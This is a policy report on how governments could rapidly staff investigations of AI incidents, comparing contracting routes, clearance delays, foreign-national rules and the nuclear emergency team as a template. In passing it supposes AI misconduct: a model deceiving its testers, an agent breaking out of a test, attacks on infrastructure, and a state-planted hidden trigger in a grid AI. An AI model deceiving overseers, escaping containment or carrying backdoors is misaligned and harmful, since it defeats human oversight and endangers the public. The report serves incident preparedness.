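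The official must also be able to question the advice. LawAI notes that agencies need enough expertise of their own to judge a contractor's work and come up with alternatives. CAISI's small staff could review the work of one or two outside teams this way but would struggle with ten.

### Would emergency powers help?

DOE's rules for partnership projects do not apply to some emergency work, including protecting life, assisting after a disaster and keeping the power distribution system running. In a national emergency, officials can request exemptions for other work. Responding to an AI attack on the grid would probably qualify straight away, but investigating a model that had only deceived its testers would not. Exempt work does not need the usual certificates, but someone still has to pay the laboratory for it.

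A disaster declaration could help fund the work. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, FEMA can assign tasks to other agencies and reimburse them from its disaster fund. Agencies doing this work can also hire temporary staff outside the normal competitive process. The act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so a purely digital incident would have to count as an "emergency", a broader category that leaves more to the president's judgment.

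The Defense Production Act would help less with staffing. It lets the president require companies to put government orders needed for national defence ahead of other customers' orders, but it excludes employment contracts, so it could not force a professor to join an investigation. It might get investigators a few hundred AI chips that a cloud company had already promised to someone else. It is much less clear that the act could make a developer hand over its model weights. Most of its powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so lawyers would need to check that they were still in force.

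### The British routes

UK ministers can give work directly to Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. For a university or company, the Procurement Act 2023 allows a public body to award a contract without competition in cases of extreme and unavoidable urgency. The body must not have caused the urgency or been able to foresee it, and must publish a notice before awarding the contract. Ministers can also make regulations that allow direct awards to protect life or public safety.

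After the incidents of 2026, a competitor that didn't get the contract might argue that UK AISI should have foreseen the need. A contract below about £135,000, including tax, could avoid this argument, because most of the act's rules don't apply to central government contracts below that value. If a university charged £10,000 a month per researcher, ten researchers for a month would cost £120,000 with VAT. Such a contract might take only days to agree if the university's lawyers were quick, though there is no good public evidence on this.

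Research grants are slower. UK AISI's Challenge Fund takes eight to ten weeks, but UKRI funded some COVID-19 projects within weeks, so ministers could ask for similar speed. As in the United States, a grant gives officials little control over the daily work.

Secondments give the institute more control, since the researcher works under its managers while the university remains the employer. Civil service rules allow secondments of up to two years without an open competition. The institute, the university and the researcher all have to agree on pay, confidentiality and who owns any results. That could take a few weeks the first time, but much less if the institute kept a standard agreement with each of its main universities.

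### The routes compared

The times below cover only the hiring or contracting step. Those marked with an asterisk are rough estimates, because there are no good public figures.

| Route | Who can use it | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE orders the work | DOE, at its own laboratories | Days* | The work must fit DOE's budget and missions |
| 2024 agreement | Commerce, by asking DOE | Days to weeks* | DOE can refuse |
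| Strategic Partnership Project | Other federal agencies | Days with a pre-approved scope, otherwise weeks or months* | Full cost, and DOE must approve |
| DHS work at the laboratories | DHS, including CISA | Similar to a partnership project* | Full cost |
| Laboratory CRADA | Developers, universities and other non-federal partners | 30 days or less for 78% in Sandia's low-risk pilot | Riskier work needs a DOE review |
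| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Federal agencies, borrowing from universities, non-profits and FFRDCs | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | The lender can recall its staff |
| Expert or consultant | Most federal agencies, hiring from anywhere | Weeks to months* | Cannot do regular employees' work |
| Schedule A, critical need | Federal agencies, hiring from almost anywhere | Usually weeks or months; days at best | 60 days' work at most |
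| Urgent contract | Federal agencies | Days to weeks* | The agency must justify the urgency |
| Standing contract | Federal agencies | Weeks to 2 months per order | Takes several months or more to set up |
| Other transaction agreement | Defense, DOE, DHS and a few others | Often months* | Needs a research purpose; Commerce cannot use it |
| NSF rapid grant | University researchers | Weeks* | Officials cannot direct the work |
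| UK urgent direct award | UK public bodies | Days to weeks* | The urgency must have been unforeseeable |
| UK research grant | Mainly university researchers | 8 to 10 weeks from the Challenge Fund | Officials cannot direct the work |
| UK secondment | Government departments, including UK AISI | Weeks* | The employer must agree |

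## Who may be let in, and how long does clearance take?

A scientist can join an investigation under contract, but also needs a clearance to read secret files. Of 100 AI experts at American universities, perhaps five could start classified work within a week and 15 within a month. Nearly all the others could still work on evidence that is confidential only for commercial reasons, which is probably most of what investigators would have needed in the incidents of 2026.

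### The levels and the waits

Most US agencies grant Secret and Top Secret clearances. Intelligence on a foreign hacking group is often sensitive compartmented information (SCI). To read it, a person must be vetted at the Top Secret level and separately admitted to the compartment. DOE's L clearance roughly matches Secret and its Q clearance roughly matches Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). In the UK, a Security Check (SC) allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) allows access to top secret material.

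Published waiting times measure different things:

| Clearance | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, US contractors | 197 days | Average of all cases, 2026 |
| Top Secret, US contractors | 243 days | Average of all cases, 2026 |
| US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months | Average for the whole vetting process |
| DOE L | 96 days | Average, early 2025 |
| DOE Q | 144 to 174 days | Average of the fastest 90%, 2024 financial year |
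| UK SC | 25 days | Target for 85% of cases |
| UK DV | 95 days | Target for 85% of cases |

The first two figures come from a report by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, on a meeting with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background investigations. The ClearanceJobs figures for DOE are older. The intelligence agencies' estimate comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, which warns that some agencies require a polygraph and that an existing clearance may not speed up the process.

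For two decades, American agencies have mostly reported average clearance times for only the fastest 90% of cases, a standard Congress set in 2004. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the government is switching to an average of all cases. On the old measure, contractors waited 156 days for a Secret clearance in late 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government-wide figure in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) was 92 days. By mid-2026, the investigation alone took 40 days. An official who asks how long a Secret clearance takes could therefore get any of four defensible answers: 40, 92, 156 or 197 days.

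Some of the older figures were also wrong. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more, mostly because of a faulty calculation method that agencies say they have since corrected. *DCSA Processing Times*, a trade blog post by Jones, points out that the council lowered its figure for Secret clearances in one quarter from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change.

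The British targets look much better, but there is little public evidence on actual waits. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) shows that the vetting service finished only 7% of DV cases within 95 days in April 2022, and only 15% of lower-level checks within 25 days that September. The minister responsible, Jarvis, told Parliament in April 2026 that the service was meeting its targets (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). When asked for average times in November 2025, he gave none and said that officials regularly review the targets, so the targets may have changed since 2023 (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*).

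According to the National Audit Office, a British department can ask for faster treatment of up to 3% of its clearance requests. A department that made 1,000 requests a year could ask for priority in 30 cases, enough for a visiting team if it had not already used them up.

### From sponsor to secure room

Scientists cannot apply for a US clearance on their own initiative. The usual path for a contractor's employee has six steps:

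1. An agency or a cleared organisation sponsors the person. This can happen before any crisis, provided the person has a role that needs access.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire. This stage averages about 20 days. Agencies and investigators reject 3.4% of cases for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection costs an average of 12.5 days.
3. Investigators check the applicant's past, which takes 59 days on average for Secret and 97 for Top Secret.
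4. Officials decide whether to grant the clearance. This now takes longer than the investigation, at 117 and 126 days.
5. For compartmented intelligence, another office must approve and brief the person.
6. The person needs a secure room and an approved computer.

DCSA created part of the delay at the fourth step by speeding up the third. The *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026) report that finishing old investigations sent so many files to the officials who decide cases that a backlog of about 12,000 built up. The agency says AI is taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but contractors' average waits do not yet reflect that. Software that approves simple cases automatically might help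 more, and 37 agencies already use it.

The fifth step may be easier to shorten. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, an Air Force pilot program cut the time for admitting contractors to compartments by 60% to 80%. The sixth step could stop a university that has no secure facility, because approval of a new one takes 12 to 18 months. Congress has created a pilot program that lets universities and small contractors use another company's classified systems instead. In a crisis, though, it would be simpler to send the professor to an already approved building, such as a weapons laboratory.

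### What can an agency shorten?

The quickest route is to find someone who already has a clearance. The Defense Department accepts a clearance from another part of the department within two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026). The Department of Energy requires a recent negative drug test but no new background review for someone with a current clearance from another agency, according to its *Defense Nuclear Security*. Transfers between other agencies can be slower, partly because some distrust each other's vetting, GAO found.

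An agency can also grant an interim clearance after a few initial checks and finish the investigation later. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* shows that the department adopted the government-wide directive on this practice in 2021. There seems to be no published average for how long contractors wait for an interim clearance. An interim Secret clearance normally doesn't give access to nuclear weapons data or compartmented intelligence, so an investigator who holds one might be able to attend a briefing on a hacked hospital but not join an inquiry into a bomb design.

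Government statistics show that about 80% of people going through vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, which took 23 days for the most sensitive posts and eight days for the middle tier, according to Jones. This decision does not by itself allow them to see anything secret.

Two presidential orders provide for exceptions. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets an agency give someone who already has a clearance access to specific information at a higher level for up to 180 days. A Sandia engineer with a Secret clearance could be allowed to read one Top Secret report this way. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, goes further by letting an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it, when there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. An agency could use this power to tell a foreign-born professor which hospital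 systems an AI agent was about to attack. It would be much harder to justify using it for a month-long study of why the agent attacked.

LawAI recommends that agencies use interim clearances more often, accept each other's clearances more readily and add investigators. It also suggests that they ask about fewer years of past drug use, or grant more waivers, because the present standards may put off experts in places like Silicon Valley. A senior Defense Department lawyer told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reviews end favourably, though this figure excludes people who never apply.

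### Citizenship and residence

Only US citizens can get an ordinary American clearance, which excludes a large share of the country's AI researchers. For years, students on temporary visas have earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 only a little over a third of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States, and about as many had earned theirs in China. Many researchers who came from abroad have since become citizens, so the share who could apply is higher than these figures suggest.

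The 1995 order lets foreigners with rare skills get limited access to classified information for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, and the person can see only what the government would be willing to release to their own country. A Canadian specialist in hidden triggers might qualify, but a Chinese specialist almost certainly would not, even after fifteen years at Stanford.

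British rules depend more on where a person has lived. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the UK for SC clearance and ten for DV, though some posts are open only to British nationals. A French lecturer who moved to Edinburgh in 2018 could therefore get SC clearance, while a British researcher just back from eight years in California might have difficulty. Roughly four in ten research postgraduates and a third of academic staff at British universities come from abroad, and the shares in AI are probably higher.

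### Foreign scientists at the national laboratories

DOE also vets foreign nationals for unclassified work. Its current rules, set out in *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (Department of Energy, 2026), date from March and cover access to information as well as buildings, so they also apply to people who log in remotely. The rules treat permanent residents as foreign nationals but exempt people who hold both US and another citizenship.

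The checks depend on a person's country. DOE recommends submitting a request at least 45 days in advance for citizens of countries on its sensitive list. But Berkeley Lab (2026) tells its staff to allow 60 days and says that reviews are taking nearly that long, with no way to speed them up. Visitors from other countries need only a submitted request, but preparing one can take about 21 days. Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to another laboratory. In December 2025, Jefferson Lab (2025) warned its partners of longer vetting for citizens of several countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba.

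The three weapons laboratories have a stricter rule. Congress has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas since April 2025. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described the restriction before it passed. The energy secretary or the head of the NNSA can waive the ban for a particular person, but must certify to Congress that the waiver serves national security.

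In exceptional circumstances, DOE's order lets a site consult counterintelligence officers instead of doing the usual checks, if the head of the local DOE office and the senior counterintelligence officer both agree. For Chinese citizens who need restricted technology, the site must wait 60 days before using this option. The order also exempts foreign "emergency response and medical personnel" who need access in an emergency. DOE presumably had firefighters and ambulance crews in mind, and a laboratory's lawyers might not want to apply the phrase to a machine-learning researcher.

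The rules may become tighter. In a June letter published by Senator Lee's office (2026), Senators Cotton and Lee complained that about 2,100 Chinese citizens had worked as laboratory employees in the 2025 financial year, with another 1,300 on long research assignments. A July draft of the *GATE Act of 2025* (Office of Representative Harrigan, 2026) would extend the ban on the four countries' citizens to all the national laboratories. The Washington Free Beacon reports that the energy secretary could make exceptions where the benefits outweighed the risks.

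Caution is reasonable because frontier model weights are an obvious target for spies. But the 2,100 have already passed DOE's checks, and some may be among the laboratories' better AI researchers. If Congress removes them, the open science laboratories will have fewer people to send to any investigation, even one that involves no secrets.

### One hundred university experts

Suppose CAISSI has the names of 100 AI researchers at American universities and wants them for classified work. Published rates cover only part of the calculation, so it also needs these assumptions:

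- Half of the 100 are US citizens.
- Five of the 50 citizens already have a current clearance, two of them with compartmented access, and agencies recognise these within a week.
- Two-thirds of the other 45 citizens, or 30 people, are willing to apply and can get leave from their universities.
- A third of these 30 get an interim Secret clearance within a month.
- Of the remaining 20, 12 get a full Secret clearance within six months. The average is slightly longer than that, but a few very slow cases usually raise such averages.
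- If all 30 applied for Top Secret with compartmented access instead, one in five would have it within six months.

| Time since the request | Secret | Top Secret with compartmented access |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 2 |
| One month | 15 | 2 |
| Six months | 27 | 8 |

The 98% approval rate makes almost no difference, because it would remove fewer than one of the 30 applicants. The number for interim clearances is the most doubtful. If nobody got one within a month, the middle row would stay at five. If DOE sponsored the applicants and took its usual 96 days or so for an L clearance, nearly all 30 might be ready within six months, for a total of about 35.

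Waiting longer would also add few people to that total, because half of the experts are not citizens and a third of the rest do not apply. But if the same 30 people had applied a year before the crisis, almost 35 could start in the first week instead of five. Agencies would need a reason to sponsor people who had no immediate classified work, which is one argument for giving the experts a formal role in advance.

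A similar British list might do better in theory. If 70 of 100 experts met the residence rules and two-thirds of those applied, about 40 could start work within 25 days under the SC target, or within 95 days under the DV target. These estimates assume that the vetting service meets its targets during a sudden rush. Some employers also make their own decision afterwards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, aims to decide DV cases within another 95 days, according to its *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024).

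### How much of an investigation has to be secret?

Much of the evidence in an AI incident belongs to a company. Logs, transcripts, training data and model weights are trade secrets, and a non-disclosure agreement can protect them without anyone needing a clearance. Under the 2009 order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so Anthropic's transcripts of its four intrusions would not become classified just because CAISSI wanted to read them on the company's premises.

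Other evidence has to stay classified. Intelligence on an attacker can reveal how a spy agency got it, and the government's secret tests of hacking ability would lose their value if developers could train models on the questions. American law can treat information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a transcript in which a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb might be restricted.

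In LawAI's scenario of a hidden trigger in a power-grid AI, companies own the weights, the system's logs and the list of ignored attacks. Researchers without security clearance could search all of these. The government would keep secret how it knew that a foreign state was responsible, and perhaps a sample of that state's earlier work. An inquiry into a commercial AI agent that broke out of a test might need no classified information.

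Officials may still classify too much, because in the first hours they will not know whether a foreign state is involved, and nobody gets into trouble for overclassifying. If they move the whole inquiry into a secure building on the first day, the example above suggests they will lose about 95 of their 100 university experts for that week.

### An open team and a classified team

A government could avoid this by running two teams from the start. The open team would work under non-disclosure agreements at the developer's offices, a university or a commercial data centre. It would reproduce the behaviour, examine the weights and test other companies' models for the same fault. The classified team would work at a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, compare the findings with what the government knows about attackers, and handle anything involving weapons. Two or three people with clearances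 would belong to both.

The open team could send all its results to the classified team. The classified team would have to be more careful when sending instructions back. If intelligence suggested that a certain phrase set off the hidden trigger, the classified team could hide it in a list of 5,000 phrases and ask the open team to test them all. The open team would learn which phrase changed the model's behaviour, but not that the government had already suspected it. Officials can also declassify a small technical detail, such as the internet address of an attacker's server, while protecting its source, as cyber agencies routinely do.

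The main weakness of this arrangement is that the teams may be unable to share what matters most. A researcher who doesn't know that a particular foreign laboratory built the trigger may spend two weeks on the wrong kind of fault instead of looking for that laboratory's habits. A list of decoys works only when the secret is short and easy to test. The questions can also reveal the secret, since a team that suddenly has to examine how a model handles Farsi will guess why. The few people who belong to both teams could easily become a bottleneck, because every request has to pass through them.

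How much clearance matters depends on the incident. Secrecy would cause few problems in an accident like this year's intrusions, so the open team should lead, and the classified team might consist of a few people checking for foreign involvement. When a state has tampered with a model, or the model may help someone build a weapon, the classified team has to lead, with laboratory staff at its core.

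The open team would face delays too. METR waited six weeks for an agreement with Anthropic, which suggests that agencies and developers would need to draft the non-disclosure terms in advance. Foreign members could also lose access suddenly. If the White House repeated its June ban on foreign users, about half of the 100 experts would have to stop work on the affected model, even though none of the evidence they used was secret.

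## Could the nuclear emergency teams be copied for AI?

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) consists largely of national laboratory scientists who already hold clearances and can start work on a nuclear emergency within hours. Most have ordinary jobs and serve on call. An AI team could copy this arrangement fairly closely, but it would lack two of NEST's advantages. The government's own laboratories employ most of the experts NEST needs, and those experts' knowledge goes out of date slowly.

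### From a hoax in Boston to a standing team

In 1974 an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear device in Boston unless he received $200,000. The threat was a hoax, but it convinced the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, that it could not have responded quickly to a real bomb, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). The commission set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team to help the FBI find and disable such devices. "Search" became "Support" in 2002, and the name now covers all of the NNSA's nuclear response units:

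- Search teams look for radioactive material with detectors in backpacks, vehicles and helicopters.
- Weapons specialists help the FBI and the military to disable a bomb and prepare it for transport. Another group deals with accidents involving American nuclear weapons.
- Regional teams, called the Radiological Assistance Program, usually reach an incident first and decide what other help it needs.
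- The Aerial Measuring System maps contamination from planes and helicopters.
- Consequence management teams measure contamination on the ground, so that officials can decide whom to evacuate.
- Forensics teams try to work out where nuclear material or a device came from.
- Home teams stay at the laboratories and analyse what the others send back. Livermore predicts how a radioactive cloud will spread, and a centre at Oak Ridge gives medical advice.

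Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore supply many of NEST's experts. Others come from the Pantex weapons plant and the Remote Sensing Laboratory, which has sites at air force bases in Nevada and Maryland. That laboratory's search teams were full-time professionals when GAO visited, so NEST does not rely only on part-time staff.

GAO counted about 950 people in the response teams in 2006. There seems to be no recent public total, but the regional teams alone had about 305 members in 2024, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024).

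The teams' budget was about $90 million in the 2005 financial year, or some $95,000 per member (very roughly $160,000 today). At that rate, an AI team of 100 people would cost $16 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole budget, though it would save money by not needing aircraft. NEST's current budget is harder to identify because it is part of a larger counterterrorism and incident response programme. That programme has $531 million for 2026, and the administration has asked for $686 million for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration / Overview*. The programme may not get the increase, because a House committee's bill would give the NNSA as a whole 17% less than it requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

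### Who gives the orders

Acts of Congress make DOE responsible for responding to weapon accidents, protecting the public from radiation and conducting nuclear forensics. The FBI investigates nuclear crimes and terrorist threats inside the United States, and the State Department leads the response to terrorism abroad. NEST gives both agencies technical help.

The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (August 2026) allows NEST's director to activate the teams and command every member, including contractors' employees, until they return home. If lives or critical infrastructure are at risk, the director can depart from DOE's rules at once and explain why in writing within 24 hours.

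The order also requires laboratories whose contracts include these terms to be able to receive a call at any hour, list the employees who may have to respond and keep them trained. Anyone who might see nuclear weapons information needs a Q clearance beforehand. Team members should keep working during a government shutdown where possible.

Some of NEST's less dramatic rules may be just as useful for an AI team. Managers at DOE's field offices must encourage staff to join NEST and give them credit for it in performance reviews. When DOE scores a contractor's safety and security each year, it leaves out incidents during NEST operations. A laboratory therefore has less reason to keep its best people at home. LawAI expects laboratories' reluctance to release such people to be a problem in an AI crisis.

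### A normal week on call

Members take time out of their day jobs to prepare, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NPR highlights Nuclear Emergency Support Team*. They train with the equipment they would use in an emergency. A standard regional team has eight people: a federal leader, a contractor captain, a scientist and others who take measurements. Regional teams exercise with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the military.

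NEST also gets a lot of practice from planned events. Its teams check stadiums before the Super Bowl, and this summer they worked at the World Cup in 11 American cities, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). In 2024 the regional teams were deploying nearly every week, Hruby said at NEST's fiftieth anniversary (*NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*). The pace can rise sharply. In the year after the attacks of September 2001, the teams deployed 227 times, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapons Incident Response Program* (2003). Those deployments took about 88,000 working hours and cost over $13 million, an average of nearly 390 hours and about $57,000 each.

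The home teams let a few specialists help many people in the field. If a customs officer's detector goes off beside a shipping container, the officer sends the reading to Triage, an on-call group whose physicists can tell from the energies of the radiation whether the source is bomb material or a harmless load of tiles. Triage typically takes 10 minutes to start the analysis and 30 to 60 minutes to give an answer (NNSA, 2008).

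The table combines that figure with times from GAO's audit, the NNSA's briefing and Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response Assets* (2017). Some of the figures are old, and the times for the team that disables bombs do not appear to be public.

| Team | Response time | Year of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (home team) | Starts in 10 minutes, answers in 30 to 60 minutes | 2008 |
| Regional team | Ready to leave in 2 hours, or 4 outside working hours | 2024 |
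| Regional team | Normally on the scene in 4 to 6 hours | 2006, 2017 |
| Search team | Ready to leave within 4 hours of the FBI's call | 2006 |
| Weapon accident team | Ready to respond within 4 hours | 2006 |

### Fukushima, March 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The same day, DOE activated its headquarters team, the home teams, Livermore's modellers and Oak Ridge's doctors, according to Kraus's *Overview of DOE/NNSA Consequence Management's (CM) Response* (2012), a presentation from Sandia. From 12 March the home team worked around the clock for about six weeks.

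The White House ordered the field team to Japan on 14 March because American citizens and troops were at risk, although Japan was not asking for it. A military aircraft took a consequence management team and aerial measuring equipment to Yokota Air Base on 16 March, and the team made a test flight that day. It took its first measurements over the plant and on the ground on 17 March, and DOE published initial data on 22 March. The first useful field work therefore came three days after the White House's order and six days after the earthquake, whereas the home team was at work within about a day.

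The aerial team flew more than 85 times and mapped contamination up to 80 kilometres from the plant. Others collected over 620 air samples and 141 soil samples. Scientists at the laboratories estimated doses for people as far away as California. Even with unrealistically bad assumptions, none of these doses was high enough to warrant evacuation or sheltering under American guidelines.

Kraus is frank about the problems. The home team had too few people, and some burned out. Leaders gave every task top priority and struggled to keep track of who was doing what across several American laboratories and places in Japan. White House officials asked for so many analyses so quickly that the scientists could not always check their work properly. Some of the first field samples were poorly collected. Several agencies also made their own predictions.

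Some parts of Sandia were reluctant to release specialists because their own projects would suffer. Kraus notes that "Jill" settled some of these disputes, and that mentioning her name was enough to settle others. This was probably Jill Hruby, who worked at Sandia then and later ran the NNSA. An AI team would need someone with similar influence at each laboratory, or contracts clear enough to make such a person unnecessary.

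Relations with other organisations were difficult too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hesitated to use Sandia's studies of this kind of accident because they had not been fully reviewed. *Aerial Measuring System in Japan* describes how the team had to work with pilots who did not know its survey patterns. The Siasat Daily's *Nuclear special team sent to Japan right after 3/11*, which summarises another news report, adds that the Japanese government was slow to use the team's data.

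The deployment was still a considerable achievement, since no consequence management team had gone abroad in an emergency before. Steven Aoki, in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), attributes the success of the wider American response to well-trained technical teams that were already available and to flexible coordination between agencies.

Fukushima is a closer parallel to an AI crisis than a terrorist's bomb would be. The reactors belonged to a private company in another country, and the Americans had trouble getting current information about their condition, but they could still measure the radiation that escaped. If a developer denied investigators access to a misbehaving model, they could likewise start with the victims' logs and with tests from ordinary customer accounts. They would learn what the model was doing, though probably not why.

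### What the auditors found

NEST's auditors have mostly criticised its logistics and management rather than its science. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Ability to Meet the Aircraft Requirements* (2003) reports that on at least 29 days in the two years to October 2002, none of the three aircraft suitable for carrying the bomb-disabling team was available. The NNSA had no formal plan for those days. It also disagreed with the Defense Department about who would fly the military members of the team.

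One of the three was a fast jet that DOE had bought mainly for emergencies. Other offices borrowed it so much that it was often too far away to return in time, and an official told inspectors that DOE could not justify leaving it idle. Computing power reserved for an AI team would attract borrowers too, because it would also be hard to justify leaving idle. Chips are easier to share than a jet, since an operator can stop a borrower's job in minutes, but the team would need a written right to take them back. The aircraft problem took years to settle, but by 2016 the NNSA had agreements with the Defense Department that covered it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the National Nuclear Security Administration's Ability* (2016).

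The latest audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Flight Concerns* (2025), concerns how NEST measures readiness. In April 2024 the Remote Sensing Laboratory's Maryland site was short of a pilot, and a manager assumed that its status had turned red. The audit found that the electronic dashboard had stayed green throughout. An official explained that only a shortage at both sites would turn the score red, because aircraft in Nevada could cover the gap. That rule may be sensible, but nobody had written it down, and flying from Nevada takes longer. An AI reserve could likewise appear ready, with 200 experts listed as available, while the only two who could adapt a developer's software to AMD chips were on holiday.

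NEST also deferred some training in the 2026 financial year, and the Department of Energy does not expect to restore full readiness until around spring 2027, according to its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

A more basic failure, according to GAO's 2006 audit, was that neither DOE nor DHS told cities that DOE could survey their normal radiation from the air. These surveys record radiation from ordinary sources, such as granite statues and hospital isotopes, so that a new source stands out later. New York's police used about $800,000 in federal grants to pay for one, and it identified more than 80 places that needed checking. No other major city had been surveyed. DOE thought that protecting cities was DHS's job, while DHS said it lacked the expertise.

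### What an AI team could copy

| Feature | NEST | An AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance in advance | Members have it before a call | Easy to copy for US citizens |
| Part-time duty | Laboratory staff serve on call | Easy at laboratories, harder at universities |
| Remote analysis | Home teams study data from the field | Even more useful, because logs are easy to send |
| Exercises | Regular, with the FBI and the military | Easy to copy, using models with planted faults |
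| Equipment | Standard detectors and aircraft | Reserved chips, and software adapted to each developer's models |
| Knowledge | Changes slowly | Can go out of date in months |
| Main employers of experts | Government laboratories | Private companies |
| Source of the danger | Usually has a physical location | May run in many places at once |

The first four features of NEST would be worth copying even if an AI team copied nothing else. Agencies now lack a reason to sponsor experts for clearance before a crisis, and membership in the team would give them one. The team would work mainly by remote analysis, with perhaps two or three people at the developer's offices and the rest reading transcripts at their own laboratories. If the evidence was secret, they would need secure rooms and networks.

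AI exercises would cost less than NEST's because nobody has to fly detectors around the country. But they would have to include the agencies that make decisions, because a drill that only tested whether specialists could find a planted fault would miss most of what went wrong at Fukushima. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular drills, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and plans that specify which events should trigger a response.

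An AI team could also copy the aerial surveys, preferably with a department responsible for them. The team could run the same few thousand tests on every frontier model at release and keep the results as a baseline. If a model later began to attack websites, investigators could check whether its behaviour had changed since release or it had always done this in certain conditions. CAISI's existing evaluations may provide part of this baseline, if the center can share them.

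NEST can extend its search by training local police and firefighters. GAO found that up to 16 people can learn the basic techniques in less than an hour. A hospital's computer staff could probably learn in an hour which logs to save and which machines to leave on, though nobody could learn to audit a frontier model that quickly.

### What would not transfer

Knowledge goes out of date faster in AI than in nuclear physics. Caesium-137, a common radioactive contaminant, gives off gamma rays of the same energy today as it did in 1974, so a physicist can use much the same reference data for a whole career. In AI, a method that worked well on one model may work less well on the next, for example because newer models write down less of their reasoning. An AI team would therefore have to practise on each important new model, perhaps every three months, and drop members who had stopped working in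 the field. Deferring training, as NEST did in 2026, would be riskier for an AI team. Skills such as preserving evidence and calculating error rates would stay useful for much longer.

The second difference, which is harder to overcome, is that AI companies own the frontier models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. NEST's experts already work for DOE's contractors, because the government's laboratories design its nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Those auditors would know the engineers and the logs before anything went wrong, and could be the AI team's first contacts. Without them, or a law or contract that guarantees access, the team might be ready in two hours and then wait six weeks for permission, as METR did.

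At an incident involving a nuclear device or bomb material, DOE officials can declare a security area on land the government does not own, and NEST's director can set up a temporary secure intelligence room inside it. An AI team with a similar power could turn part of a developer's office into a classified workspace in hours rather than waiting 12 to 18 months for a new facility. Congress would probably have to create that power, because the existing one covers nuclear devices, materials and secrets.

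Finally, a bomb is in one place at a time, and the danger is over once NEST has removed it. Someone who steals a model's weights can run copies in several countries, so deleting one would achieve little, and no detector can find them from the air. The problem is less serious when only the developer has the weights, because the company knows where its model runs and can usually shut it down faster than anyone could find a hidden bomb. For an open-weight model, the team might help most by describing the fault clearly enough for thousands of users to act on the description.

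### Which department should host the team?

LawAI suggests four possible homes for a reserve of AI experts: DOE, DHS, NIST and the White House. The case for DOE is that it already runs NEST. It has a round-the-clock watch office, contracts that oblige laboratories to provide staff, and a way to put them under one commander. In fiscal year 2026 the NNSA bought a building in Albuquerque for NEST's home teams, and it wants to add rooms there for top-secret intelligence work, which an AI team could perhaps share.

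The NNSA office that manages NEST also oversees the people who test frontier models for nuclear and radiological knowledge, and it studies how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. According to its budget request, it wants to develop and retain nuclear experts who can do this testing at the right level of classification.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue for adapting the weapons laboratories to AI. They write from Los Alamos, which would benefit, but they also describe some of the laboratories' weaknesses. Defence organisations lack suitable computers and cannot buy quickly, so they can make little use of the most powerful models. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade. A team that has to learn a new model every few months might fit badly into such an organisation.

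The limits of DOE's mission are a bigger problem. The August order lets NEST help with other DOE missions when it has unique skills, which could cover an AI attack on the power grid. But an AI agent that breaks into a software company may not be DOE's responsibility. DOE might also classify too much, which would exclude many university experts. And its laboratories have become partners of the companies they might have to investigate.

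NIST's advantage is CAISI, which employs people who test AI models and has agreements with the developers. NIST can work with foreign researchers more easily than a weapons laboratory can, and companies may speak more openly to a standards agency than to one that makes nuclear weapons. NIST also has some experience of investigations, because federal law lets it examine serious building collapses, but those inquiries often take years. CAISI is probably too small at present to run an on-call service.

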